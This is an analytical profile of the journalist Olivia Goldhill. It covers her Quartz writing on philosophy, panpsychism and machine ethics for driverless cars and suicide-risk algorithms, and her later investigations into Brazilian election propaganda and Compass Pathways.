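# Olivia Goldhill: a journalist's path from philosophy and machine ethics to health investigations

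## From The Daily Telegraph to a philosophy beat at Quartz

Olivia Goldhill is an investigative journalist at STAT, a news organisation that covers health and medicine. Goldhill moved from *The Daily Telegraph* in London to Quartz, an online business publication, and then to STAT. For much of the Quartz period, Goldhill regularly reported on academic philosophy, which few journalists do. The articles on self-driving cars and machine morality date from those years, and investigations of health care and psychedelic drugs followed.

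Goldhill majored in philosophy at Harvard, focusing on the early existentialists, and later took a master's degree in journalism at City University London. Goldhill's first journalism job was at The Telegraph, where feature writing left room for long articles and Goldhill began to work in philosophical references, as Goldhill told the philosopher Skye Cleary in *Writing Popular Philosophy*, a January 2017 interview on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA). Goldhill joined Quartz in 2015 and left in October 2020, according to Quartz's staff page. Roush (2020), in *STAT News hires Quartz's Goldhill as investigative reporter*, gave 29 October as the first day at STAT. Goldhill's first book, *Empire of the Mind*, about the contest over psychedelic medicine, comes out in Britain from Profile Books on 18 February 2027.

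### Philosophy as an "obsession"

A beat is the subject area that a reporter covers regularly, such as energy or the courts. Quartz set out to do without beats, which its global news editor, Gideon Lichfield, argued were a management convenience left over from newspapers that came in sections. Reporters would instead follow "phenomena" (quoted in Knight Science Journalism, 2012), which Quartz called obsessions. Climate change would replace "the environment", and the financial crisis would replace "financial markets". According to Talking Biz News, Quartz's editor, Kevin Delaney, looked for reporters with their own ideas, since a reporter without a beat has no steady flow of news to draw on. Quartz's Zach Seward admitted to Nieman Reports that on bad days "obsession" was only a glorified word for a beat.

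By Lichfield's definition, philosophy looks much like an old-fashioned beat, since it is a discipline and hardly a phenomenon. But Goldhill was free to propose it as a main obsession, and Quartz agreed, although neither knew of another journalist who covered the subject for a mainstream readership. Goldhill always covered other subjects too. The Quartz pieces that Government Executive republished include Kierkegaard on busyness and Aristotle on Donald Trump's speaking style, but also coffee and liver disease, and the 2016 shooting at an Orlando nightclub.

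By early 2017 Goldhill could sort the beat's articles into three kinds: philosophical perspectives on current issues, developments and interviews from academic philosophy, and pieces about public figures who draw on philosophical ideas. Current politics was the hardest subject to cover. Goldhill wanted philosophers' views on the 2016 US election but found them frustratingly hard to get. An article Goldhill wrote after the first debate between Trump and Hillary Clinton drew few readers. It used social constructivism, roughly the view that societies make much of what they treat as fact, to explain why the candidates contradicted each other even on factual matters.

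The most-read article was about Blaise Pascal, who advised in the seventeenth century that anyone who wants to change a person's mind should first grant what that person has right. Goldhill found the passage through the website Brain Pickings and put it to a psychology professor, who said that current evidence strongly supports it. Goldhill often paired old ideas with new science in this way, such as Plato with neuroscience, or Buddhist ideas about a changing self with cognitive science. This method makes for readable articles, but old texts are often vague enough to match some modern finding, and one expert's agreement is weak evidence that the match is more than a resemblance.

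In the same interview, Goldhill named Kierkegaard as the favourite philosopher, because he refused to treat morality, God or suffering as simply logical matters. Goldhill distrusted any thinker who tried to explain such things with "a neat set of rules", and was drawn to the existentialist idea that people have to create meaning rather than find it. Goldhill then spent several years reporting on attempts to program morality into machines.

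Goldhill also thought academic departments were far too rigidly separated. Goldhill believed that scientists should not dismiss philosophers, and that philosophers of mind needed "really deep engagement" with psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence. Goldhill said one Quartz article on a rare neurological disorder had led AI professors to begin new research projects, but named neither the professors nor the projects.

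### Bill Nye changes his mind

The scientist Goldhill had most in mind was Bill Nye, the American science educator and television presenter. In a February 2016 Big Think video, *Hey Bill Nye! Does Science Have All the Answers*, Nye answered a philosophy student who asked whether philosophy was a "meaningless topic". He said it was "important for a while" but warned that it could lead to arguing in circles and did not always give surprising answers. He recommended that anyone who doubted that the senses detect something real drop a hammer on their foot.

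Goldhill replied about a week later in Quartz with *Why are so many smart people such idiots about philosophy?*, which answered Nye's remarks one at a time. The hammer experiment was the easiest to rebut, because a person would feel the same pain in the foot whether the hammer was real or part of a perfect illusion. Goldhill noted that this kind of argument is called *argumentum ad lapidem*, or appeal to the stone. The name refers to Samuel Johnson, who kicked a stone to refute George Berkeley's claim that matter does not exist independently of minds.

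Nye had also misread Descartes. He asked whether people who stop thinking about their existence cease to exist, and supposed that they probably do not, but Descartes never said they would. "I think, therefore I am" means that thinkers can be certain they exist because they are thinking. It does not imply that anyone who is not thinking does not exist, just as "if it is raining, the street is wet" does not imply that the street is dry whenever it is not raining.

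Nye was confident that the sun would rise tomorrow. Goldhill answered that philosophers are confident of it too, but have difficulty justifying that confidence. David Hume argued that people see one event follow another and presume a cause, without ever observing the causing itself. Ned Hall, who chaired Harvard's philosophy department, added that scientific reasoning relies on unstated assumptions about the simplicity of nature, and that philosophers are practised at noticing them.

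The rebuttal was right on its main points but hasty on some smaller ones. Goldhill cited relativity and quantum physics as evidence that the senses mislead. Both show that everyday perception is a poor guide to very fast or very small things, but physicists learned this by reading instruments with their eyes, so the examples do little to support doubting perception altogether. Goldhill also wrote that philosophers devised formal logic "a little over 100 years ago", which is roughly true of modern symbolic logic but leaves out Aristotle's logic.

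Others also criticized the video. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whose blog Goldhill cited, went through it nearly line by line in *Mike, Don't Listen to Bill Nye About Philosophy*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. So it was not obvious whose criticism had changed Nye's mind. In the January 2017 interview, Goldhill reported that a few months after her article, Nye told *The New York Times* that he had been "legitimately criticized" and had started reading philosophy. The newspaper linked to her article where it mentioned the criticism, and Goldhill cautiously concluded that her article had persuaded him. The link is weak evidence for that because it indicates which article the newspaper's staff had found, and Nye might have been thinking of a different one.

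In April 2017, in a telephone call that Goldhill described in Quartz's *Bill Nye, the science guy, says I convinced him*, Nye thanked Goldhill for "that critical article" and said it had made him reconsider. He learned about philosophy from a friend, David Kyle Johnson, a philosophy professor at King's College in Pennsylvania. Nye had begun talking with Johnson, listened to his lectures, and read his book until the copy fell apart.

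From all this, Nye learned mainly about epistemology, the study of knowledge, and in particular the idea that knowledge is justified true belief. He now saw science and philosophy as closely connected and had given a chapter of his next book to the history. Goldhill reported the definition but didn't mention its best-known problem. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which a person's justified belief is true only by luck and so doesn't seem to be knowledge. For example, someone might look at a stopped clock at the one moment it happens to be right. Nye also kept some of his old impatience, and called the idea that humans live in a computer simulation "completely unreasonable". Goldhill attributed that idea to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, but his published argument is more guarded. It concludes that either civilisations almost never reach the ability to run such simulations,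 or they almost never choose to, or people like us are almost certainly in one.

### Spoons, stones and panpsychism

On 27 January 2018 Quartz published Goldhill's article on panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of all matter. Its headline was *The idea that everything from spoons to stones are conscious is gaining academic credibility*. Goldhill began, "Consciousness permeates reality." She conceded that this sounds like "easily-dismissible bunkum", but wrote that credible philosophers, neuroscientists and physicists were taking it more seriously as traditional explanations of consciousness failed.

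This failure is what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem, the question of why any physical process should come with experience at all. A complete account of the brain might explain how a person sees red, names it and stops the car, but not why seeing red feels like anything. Materialists hold that a physical explanation will eventually be enough. Dualists add a separate, non-physical mind and then have to explain how it affects the body. Panpsychists try to avoid both problems by treating experience as a basic feature of matter.

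Goldhill's main source for the positive argument was Philip Goff, then a philosophy professor at Central European University in Budapest. In the extract in Slashdot's *Do Particles Have Consciousness?*, Goff tells Quartz that physical science reveals less about the nature of matter than people assume. He had given his full reasoning the previous year in an essay, *The Case For Panpsychism*. Physics describes what things do. It characterises mass by the way mass curves spacetime, and the curvature of spacetime by its effect on things with mass. If that were all there was to either of them, the definitions would be circular and would not explain what either one is. So matter, Goff argues, must have some intrinsic nature beyond its behaviour, which physics does not describe.

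Goff thinks people know the intrinsic nature of matter in only one place, their own brains, where it involves consciousness. The simplest guess is that the rest of matter resembles the part we know. On this view, electrons have some extremely rudimentary kind of experience, though not thoughts or moods, and the richer experience of animals is somehow built from it.

Goldhill gave proper space to panpsychism's largest gap, which philosophers call the combination problem, in a passage that appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *The idea that everything from spoons to stones is conscious*. A brain contains an enormous number of particles, and if each has a tiny experience, it is unclear how these add up to one person with a single point of view. Similarly, putting a hundred people with mild headaches in a room does not create another person with a terrible headache. Some panpsychists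 start instead from a conscious universe, but they must then explain how it divides into separate minds.

In the article, Chalmers is more a sympathetic guide than an advocate. In a passage quoted in the online forum thread *Deep Thoughts*, he describes a philosopher's path from materialism to dualism, then panpsychism, and finally idealism, the belief that only conscious experience exists. He also repeats the philosopher John Perry's joke that if you think about consciousness long enough, "you either become a panpsychist or you ..."

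### Anil Seth's objection

The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied to the article on the blog NeuroBanter. Seth accepted that people were discussing panpsychism more often and more openly, but wrote that it was still a fringe position in the science of consciousness and that the field was getting on well without it. A visitor to the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, Seth wrote, would hear arguments about how to test the role of the prefrontal cortex in visual judgement, and almost nothing about panpsychism.

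Seth then challenged the hard problem itself, which draws much of its force from imagining a "zombie", a creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. Seth considers such exercises weak evidence, because what people can imagine depends on how little they know. For example, only someone ignorant of aerodynamics can picture a Boeing 787 flying backwards. He thinks researchers do better to work on what he calls the "real problem", which means explaining the mechanisms behind particular features of consciousness, such as the difference between wakefulness and anaesthesia or the sense of owning a body. This work already helps doctors look for awareness in patients with brain injuries.

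Critics will say that no amount of this explains why there is experience at all. Seth's first answer was to wait and see. Scientists once thought that life needed a vital force beyond chemistry, and the mystery faded as biologists explained one property of living things after another. The mystery of consciousness may fade in the same way, although Seth admitted that the analogy is imperfect. His second answer was that people want an explanation of consciousness to feel satisfying, whereas they ask other sciences only for explanations that yield testable predictions.

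One of Seth's criticisms concerned Goldhill's statement that integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's mathematical account of consciousness, shares the panpsychist view of matter. He said this is true only of Tononi's own version, which identifies consciousness with integrated information and calculates the amount from all the states a system could be in, including states it never enters. Seth and Adam Barrett had devised a measure that uses only the states a system actually passes through. Their measure is easier to apply, and researchers can use it to relate brain activity to experience without claiming that consciousness *is* information.

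Seth's main objection to panpsychism was that nobody can test it. Goldhill had cited the physicist Arthur Eddington as an early sympathiser. Seth found the choice odd, since Eddington is famous for eclipse observations that supported general relativity and so showed that an outlandish theory could pass a test. Seth also warned against giving panpsychism extra weight just because a few celebrated researchers favour it.

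### The panpsychist reply

Goff accepts the point about testing. "Strictly speaking, it cannot be tested," he wrote in a later essay, which drew a scornful response in Why Evolution Is True's *Oy! LiveScience touts panpsychism as the solution to the hard problem* (2019). Goff argues that experience itself is a fact a theory must accommodate, and that panpsychism does so most simply. An experiment that links a brain state to an experience fits panpsychism and materialism equally well, so on this view Seth's research programme can succeed completely without deciding between them.

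The reply to "wait and see" is stronger. In a paper in Durham University's repository, Goff argues that the obstacle is one of principle, not the immaturity of current theories. Physical science uses quantitative concepts that any observer can apply, whereas experience has qualities that its subject knows from the inside, and no amount of the former will add up to the latter. This also weakens the comparison with life. Believers in a vital force could not explain growth, reproduction and self-repair, but these are things organisms do, and mechanisms are good at explaining what things do. If experience is something more than behaviour, the precedent does not apply. Seth would say that whether it is something more is the very point in dispute, and that better science tends to wear away intuitions like people's sense of a permanent gap.

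The argument from simplicity looks weaker. Goff compares it to the case for special relativity, which physicists accepted as the most elegant account of the data. But special relativity also made new predictions that could have failed. Goff's argument also generalises from brains, a tiny and very unusual sample of matter, to all matter. *Why Evolution Is True* objected that by the same reasoning rocks should metabolise a little. Goff can answer that the cases differ because metabolism is behaviour, but this returns the dispute to the supposed gap between behaviour and experience.

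The combination problem is a more serious objection to panpsychism than untestability, because it undermines the theory's purpose, which is to explain consciousness. If nobody can say how small experiences make a large one, the theory has replaced one explanatory gap with another. In an earlier paper, written while he was at the University of Birmingham, Goff argued that this problem leaves panpsychism "no help at all in explaining consciousness". He later came to treat combination as a problem for long-term research, which is reasonable as far as it goes but is also a version of "wait and see".

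### What the headline did

Goff's claim is about the basic constituents of matter rather than objects such as spoons, and Goff later told Cook, in an interview for *Scientific American*, that it "doesn't mean that literally everything is conscious." A stone could consist of particles that have experience and still have none of its own. Goldhill's article allowed for this. It explained that a solution to the combination problem would settle which complex systems, including inanimate objects, count as conscious. The article therefore left open whether such objects are conscious, but the headline presented the idea that they are as one on the rise. Editors write many headlines, so the wording may not have been Goldhill's. The mistake was also easy to make, as the magazine *Philosophy Now* introduced Goff's own essay with the line that Goff "thinks that everything has some degree of consciousness".

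"Gaining academic credibility" holds up better, provided that readers take it to mean panpsychism was becoming more accepted. Even Seth agreed that the discussion had grown. But the phrase is misleading as a description of where the field stood, since Scientific American has reported that panpsychism runs against majority opinion in both philosophy and the physical sciences. A once-ridiculed view can become respectable and still have few adherents, and readers couldn't tell from the headline alone how far panpsychism had come.

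Within five days, PJ Media had turned the wording into *'Credible Philosophers' Attribute Consciousness to Inanimate Objects Like Rocks and Tableware* (2018). That piece also said that Goldhill "asserts" that consciousness permeates reality. Her opening had made this misreading easy by stating the panpsychists' thesis without attributing it to them. A few words of attribution in the first sentence would have prevented it.

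In the 2017 interview, Goldhill had given academics two pieces of advice that are in tension here. She suggested looking for the idea that would raise eyebrows at a dinner party of non-philosophers, and said that simple writing should be no less accurate. The idea that an electron has experiences would surprise most non-philosophers, and it accurately describes what Goff believes.

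## Reporting on moral machines, 2015 to 2018

Driverless cars suited Goldhill's beat because they seemed to turn an old thought experiment into an engineering problem. Goldhill wrote about this in late 2015 in the Quartz article *Should driverless cars kill their own passengers to save a pedestrian?*, which describes a hypothetical self-driving car that is heading for a group of pedestrians and can miss them only by driving off a cliff. What the car should do is a question in machine ethics, the attempt to build machines whose decisions follow moral rules or learned moral judgments. Goldhill was still reporting on it in 2018. The articles are about how machines should treat people and don't cover what people might owe machines.

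### The passenger and the pedestrian

The cliff case is a variant of the trolley problem, a thought experiment that asks whether to redirect a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Many people would redirect it. But most also think it wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body, although this too would kill one person and save five. People's intuitions evidently depend on more than the number of deaths.

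Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. By that standard, the car should save as many people as possible, inside or outside. If swerving into a wall would kill five passengers, the car should keep going even if it hits a pedestrian. Goldhill called the details of the theory, as John Stuart Mill set them out, "difficult to dispute", then discussed philosophers who disagree.

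Helen Frowe, a professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University, told Goldhill that it also matters who is responsible for the danger. People have a strict duty not to kill, and anyone who chooses to ride in a self-driving car imposes a risk on others. So four adult passengers should die rather than hit one pedestrian, whereas a utilitarian would save the four. Frowe thought it would take more than ten adults in the car, "maybe a busload", to justify killing the pedestrian. Children are not responsible for the risk, so fewer of them would justify it, but two would not be enough.

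Frowe's argument is weaker if driverless cars turn out to be much safer than ordinary ones. A passenger would then have put pedestrians in less danger than someone who drove to work, and it seems harsh that the passenger should die after making the more careful choice. Frowe could answer that the passenger still imposed some risk, while the pedestrian imposed hardly any.

Goldhill also reported on a study in which a team led by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, of the Toulouse School of Economics, presented about 900 people with crash scenarios involving self-driving cars. According to Goldhill, 75% of them thought the car should always swerve and kill its passenger, "even to save just one pedestrian". Neatorama's *Ethical Question* (2015) repeated the figure and called the answer "very noble of them".

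Goldhill's figure is probably wrong. She seems to have attached the result for saving ten people to the case of saving one. Popular Science's *Who will driverless cars decide to kill* reported more than 75% support for sacrificing the passenger to save ten people, and around 50% for saving one. Bonnefon's team posted *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* in October 2015, continued its surveys until November, and published the final paper in *Science* in 2016. In the annotated text, Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, 76% of the 182 people in one survey thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Another survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100, and average approval for saving just one was 23%, which is even further from Goldhill's figure.

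The mistake matters because the two theories in the article differ on the one-for-one case. Killing one passenger to save one pedestrian saves no lives on balance, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer it, but Frowe does. If 75% of people had favoured it, most of the public would have agreed with Frowe. The *Science* results suggest instead that most people judge by the number of lives saved, and do not think passengers should die merely because they chose to ride.

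Bonnefon's team also found that people were reluctant to buy the kind of car they praised. In one survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save a greater number of people. Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. The researchers concluded that such a law could lead to more deaths overall, since it might discourage people from buying cars that would prevent most crashes. The participants were Americans paid 25 cents each to answer online questions about cars that none of them could yet buy, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The gap between what people praised and what they would buy is easier to believe because it appeared in more than one survey.

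### Teaching a machine by example

In *Can we trust robots to make moral decisions?*, published on 3 April, Goldhill (2016) turned from cars to machines in general. The article began with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to talk like a teenage girl. Less than 24 hours after Tay joined Twitter, trolls had led it to praise Hitler. Goldhill noted that Microsoft had not designed Tay to be moral, but that plenty of other machines do work with ethical consequences.

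Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology were trying to program international law into such machines so that their decisions would automatically comply with it. Karl Stephan, a professor of electrical engineering at Texas State University, discussed Goldhill's article in MercatorNet's *Will robots ever have moral authority?* and compared the project to a legal assistant with perfect recall.

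The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, who are married, used examples instead of explicit rules. Their program advises people who care for elderly patients. The Andersons give it a few problem cases and what they would do in each, and the program works out what to do in similar ones. For instance, the cases might concern patients who refuse their medicine. The Andersons might respect the refusal when a missed dose would do little harm, and call a doctor when it would be dangerous. The program then has to determine where a new patient falls between those two cases.

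Tay had also learned its behaviour from people, and a program that learns from examples is only as reliable as the people who supply them. The Andersons choose their examples carefully, but a program trained on their judgments will also reproduce their mistakes. Anderson and the other professors Goldhill interviewed agreed that machines should stay out of morally controversial areas. That limit is sensible for an advice program, which can leave a hard case to a nurse, but a car heading for a cliff has no time to consult anyone, and Goldhill's previous article had shown how controversial its choice would be.

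Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics and emerging technology group at California Polytechnic State University, doubted that the project could work at all. In the extract in Stanford CIS's *Can we trust robots to make moral decisions?*, he told Goldhill that ethics may be internally inconsistent, so a program built on it might crash when it met a paradox. This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete moral code in software, although most people manage despite holding inconsistent moral views. It is less of a problem for the Andersons, whose program needs to be consistent only about a narrow set of decisions.

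Lin also doubted that handing moral decisions to machines would be good for people, even if it worked. He compared it to wearing an exoskeleton that did all one's running and lifting, and asked how anyone could develop character "without using their moral muscle". The comparison fits a nurse who stops thinking about patients because a program does it, but not an emergency on the road, where a human driver would have reacted by reflex without making a moral judgment.

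Stephan complained in MercatorNet that Goldhill had not directly addressed moral authority, which he thinks only people can have. If a robot in a rest home does something terrible, he argued, the police will go after those who built, owned and operated it rather than take the robot to jail. He gave the example of bank lending. His father, a loan officer in the 1960s, relied on references and gut feeling, while later loan officers worked largely from a computer-generated credit score. Yet when the housing market crashed, nobody blamed the computers alone, and the people who had trusted the forecasts were still responsible.

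Stephan is persuasive about responsibility, but people can be responsible for a decision they delegated, so it does not follow that machines should never make the decision. His claim that authority belongs only to persons rests on a difference in kind between humans and robots, which he asserts and deliberately does not defend. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) took a more direct approach by challenging the reasons researchers give for building moral machines, such as preventing harm and winning public trust.

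### What "92% accurate" meant

Goldhill probably also wrote Quartz's June 2017 article on predicting suicide, though its authorship is less certain than that of the other three. The article was about Colin Walsh, a doctor and data scientist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, who had trained algorithms to estimate a patient's risk of attempting suicide. The algorithms used ordinary hospital data such as age, gender, zip code, medications and earlier diagnoses.

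Walsh's team began with 5,167 patients who had come to the hospital with signs of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The researchers read every case and identified 3,250 suicide attempts. They then trained algorithms to distinguish these patients from the remaining 1,917, who had no evidence of suicidal intent. The predictions were even better when the team compared the attempts with 12,695 randomly selected patients who had no recorded history of one. Taking melatonin was a surprisingly strong predictor. Walsh suggested that the prescriptions were a sign of sleep disorders, and did not think melatonin made anyone suicidal.

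Quartz reported that the predictions were 80–90% accurate for a suicide attempt within two years and 92% accurate for one within a week. These percentages are probably values of the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a standard measure for such models, rather than the share of predictions that were right, as most readers would assume. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who attempted suicide than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

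A test can have a high AUROC even if most of its warnings are false, because the share of correct warnings also depends on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the population. For example, a test might flag 90% of the patients who will attempt suicide (its sensitivity) and correctly clear 90% of those who will not (its specificity). If 1 in 1,000 patients will make an attempt, then among 100,000 patients the test flags 90 of the 100 who will, but also 9,990 of the 99,900 who will not. Only 90 of the 10,080 flagged patients, or 0.9%, are true cases.

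The base rate in Walsh's main sample was 62.9%, far above 1 in 1,000, according to *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a systematic review. At the threshold in the review, the model caught 98.3% of the attempts but cleared only 58.2% of the other patients, and 79.9% of its flags were correct. Flagging every patient would have been right 62.9% of the time. The review also covers a 2022 study by Wilimitis and colleagues of 120,398 general hospital patients, in which the base rate was 0.4%. Specificity was much higher in that study, at 95%, but only 4.8% of the flags were correct.

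Such a model could still be useful. Only 4.8% of its flags are right, but the patients it flags are at about twelve times the average risk, and asking them a few questions takes little effort. A flag would be a poor reason to hospitalise anyone against their will. Quartz did ask what doctors should do with a prediction, and Walsh admitted he found it unnerving that he might in effect be following a machine's orders. But readers could not judge how worrying that was without knowing how often the machine would be wrong.

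Later tests of the Vanderbilt work had mixed results. Researchers trained a model on the same 3,250 attempts and 12,695 comparison patients, and it began running silently in the hospital's records system in 2019, according to *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning to Predict Risk*. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) followed 77,973 patients and found that the model performed well outside psychiatric settings. But its performance varied between settings, and they advised hospitals to recalibrate it before using it somewhere new.

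The model did much worse with emergency patients who already had suicidal thoughts. In *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients*, its AUROC was 0.645 at Vanderbilt and 0.547, barely better than guessing, on a second dataset. Prediction is harder in this group because every patient shares one of the most obvious warning signs, but doctors could use the help. A model that used psychosocial factors from clinical notes reached 0.726 and 0.685.

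In 2017 Walsh expected to be testing an intervention within two years. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025), the randomised trial of alerts that used the model to prompt suicide screening, appeared more than seven years later.

### One crash, two theories

By the end of February 2018, Goldhill had returned to the trolley problem with a more practical story, *Philosophers are building ethical algorithms to help control self-driving cars*. Nicholas Evans, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, was working with two other philosophers and an engineer to turn moral theories into code. The National Science Foundation had given the project about $556,000. Evans wanted to simulate crashes and see who would die under each theory, so that manufacturers and the public could use that information to decide. He was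 not trying to show which theory was right.

Evans had described a possible rule to Webster (2017), in *Asst. Prof. Nicholas Evans to Lead $556,000 Study*. A self-driving car approaching a school bus could first discard every option that would harm its own passenger, then choose the remaining option that would do the least harm to the children. The table uses invented numbers to compare three options for such a car.

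| Option | Passenger's risk of death | Expected deaths on the bus | Expected deaths in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer into a ditch | 40% | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brake in lane | 5% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Swerve and clip the bus | 0% | 2 | 2.00 |

Under a utilitarian algorithm that weighs everyone equally, the car steers into the ditch, which has the lowest total, 0.40. The passenger-first rule excludes both the ditch and braking because they put the passenger at risk, so the car clips the bus, killing two children on average. Evans conceded that this rule was too simple, since most people would accept a minor injury to the passenger to spare 20 or 30 children a serious one. If the rule tolerates a 5% risk to the passenger, the car brakes. The car's behaviour then depends heavily on where the programmer sets that limit, which can't be derived from a general duty to protect oneself.

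The total number of deaths also doesn't show who dies. Evans told Goldhill that two theories might save the same number of people, but that those who died would be mostly over 50 with one theory and mostly under 30 with the other. He also worried that if cars reliably swerve to avoid pedestrians, someone could step into the road to kill a passenger.

Goldhill devoted the last part of the article to Lin's broader questions about driverless cars. Lin asked who is liable when a car's programming puts someone at risk, whether people would drink more once they no longer had to drive home, and whether fewer road deaths would mean fewer organs for transplant. Goldhill concluded that "no algorithm or philosophical theory can make driverless cars perfectly moral", which fits the distrust of neat moral rules in the 2017 interview. But perfect morality is a very high standard, and Evans was only trying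 to make the trade-offs visible.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues published the project's main results in *Modelling Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles Using Crash Data* (2022). They combined crash data with moral theory to examine how far a car may favour its own passenger in each of three scenarios. They found that a driverless car sometimes has options a human driver lacks, so copying the most ethical human driver would not always produce the right action. They also argued that people who disagree in theory can often find a compromise once they know the real risks. The work was a proof of principle, far from software a manufacturer could install, but it gives some support to Evans's hope that better information would make the moral argument easier.

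### Do trolley cases mislead engineers?

In a 2018 article, Goldhill called driverless cars "a real-life enactment" of the trolley problem. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argued that this picture gets the technology wrong. A car makes a long sequence of choices with imperfect sensors, whereas the bystander at the lever makes one choice and knows exactly what will follow. Roff expected engineers to program the car with a method called a partially observed Markov decision process. The car assigns a probability to each possible state of the road, such as whether a shape ahead is a pedestrian, then takes an action, gets new readings and updates the probabilities. Through training, it learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes expected reward over time.

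A car of this kind could learn to handle trolley cases only by practising them hundreds or thousands of times, and engineers would first have to tell it which outcome was right. Philosophers disagree about that, so Roff said the mathematics cannot help. Roff thought people should look instead at how engineers choose the rewards, because those choices are the moral decisions.

Lin had defended trolley cases as a way to isolate particular questions, such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. This seems right, and compatible with most of Roff's argument. Even when the outcome is uncertain, whoever sets the rewards must still decide how to weigh risk to a passenger against risk to a pedestrian. Goldhill had also conceded in 2015 that a car would very rarely face just two options and be certain that both were deadly. Roff's criticism applies better to the attention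 such cases receive. Evans himself described a more ordinary problem to CAI, a public radio station on Cape Cod. Some detection systems are worse at spotting dark-skinned pedestrians, which makes a car more likely to hit them even when it faces no dilemma.

Alam, Zhang and colleagues analysed 970 collision reports that companies testing or running driverless cars filed in California between October 2014 and March 2026. The most common category, a type of rear-end crash, made up 27.4% of the reports. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that researchers have nevertheless paid far more attention to sacrificial dilemmas than to merging, changing lanes or approaching a junction.

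The people who build and regulate self-driving cars disagree about whether a car makes decisions. In the interviews for *‘That’s just weird’*, some experts thought a car's choices were merely the result of outside factors, including its programmers, which is close to Stephan's view. Others thought the car does make decisions, but that these differ fundamentally from a human driver's because none of them are reflexes.

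## Investigations at Quartz and STAT, 2018 to the present

From 2018 Goldhill increasingly investigated companies and charities. For these stories she needed contracts, tax forms, court filings and people willing to criticise former colleagues, whereas for an article about Kierkegaard she had needed a book and a professor to interview.

### Propaganda in Brazil

Goldhill belonged to a Quartz team that investigated online political propaganda. Her work on the misuse of data to fuel propaganda in Brazil made her a finalist for a 2020 Livingston Award, according to Quartz's *Olivia Goldhill*. The awards go to journalists under 35, and the 56 finalist entries were chosen from more than 500. Wallace House's *Announcing the 2020 Livingston Award Finalists* (2020) lists her among the international finalists. Brett Murphy of the USA Today Network won the international prize for a story about an American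 military raid.

The list of finalists doesn't give titles. The nominated work was probably an article on WhatsApp and the 2018 election of Jair Bolsonaro (Quartz, 2019). Its year and subject match the nomination, but Goldhill's byline on it is unconfirmed. The article begins with the politician Manuela d'Ávila, who was carrying her six-week-old baby in a sling when a stranger started hitting the sling and asked whether she had bought it in Miami. The stranger was repeating a false story about d'Ávila's shopping abroad. When d'Ávila ran for vice-president in 2018, millions of people saw messages with other false claims, such as that her running mate, Fernando Haddad, wanted children to become state property at the age of five. The article's central claim was that these lies had not spread organically.

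Personal data matter here because sending WhatsApp messages to strangers requires their phone numbers. In October 2018 the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* alleged that companies had paid for mass messages supporting Bolsonaro and attacking the Workers' Party, according to InternetLab's *WhatsApp Spam Report* (2019). The marketing agencies took the numbers from outside databases, according to Poynter (2019). RioOnWatch's *How WhatsApp Turned Brazil’s 2018 Elections Upside-Down* explains that this would have been illegal because companies may not donate to campaigns, campaigns must declare all their spending, and nobody may buy lists of phone numbers to spread political content. Bolsonaro's government dismissed the report as "fake news".

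*WhatsApp fake news during Brazil election ‘favoured Bolsonaro’* (Avelar, 2019) describes a *Guardian* analysis of 11,957 viral messages from 296 group chats. About 42% of the right-wing items contained claims that fact-checkers had found false, compared with less than 3% of the left-wing ones. The figures don't show who paid for the messages or whether they changed any votes. In October 2021 Brazil's top electoral court rejected two cases that sought to unseat Bolsonaro over the mass messaging.

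### Compass and the supply of psilocybin

In November 2018 Quartz published Goldhill's *A Millionaire Couple is Threatening to Create a Magic Mushroom Monopoly*, about George Goldsmith and Ekaterina Malievskaia, the founders of Compass Pathways. The London company, backed by the investor Peter Thiel, wanted to sell psilocybin, the psychedelic compound in magic mushrooms, as a treatment for depression. It was testing a form of psychedelic therapy, in which patients take the drug and have sessions with a therapist or guide. Quartz spoke to nine experts who had advised the couple and later came to distrust their aims.

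Much of the resentment came from how the company began. In June 2015 the couple set up a charity in California, also called Compass, to study psilocybin for anxiety in dying patients. Researchers advised it without pay, and some flew to the Isle of Man at the couple's expense to see a hospice where the charity planned a trial. Katherine MacLean, who had run psilocybin trials at Johns Hopkins University, wrote a research protocol for it. In June 2016 the couple created the for-profit company without telling the four early advisers Quartz interviewed. Malievskaia later wrote that the couple did not decide to start the company until February 2017, which was eight months after they created it.

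The charity's tax forms listed $217,671 of intangible assets in 2015, none in 2016, and a transfer of $142,252 of intellectual property to the couple in 2017. When an American charity closes, its remaining assets must go to other charities. "It looks fishy," said Brian Frye, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, but the forms were not detailed enough to prove any abuse. Compass replied that the couple had supplied all the charity's money and had obeyed the law. So no outside donor had lost money, although the researchers had given free advice that they might not have given to a company.

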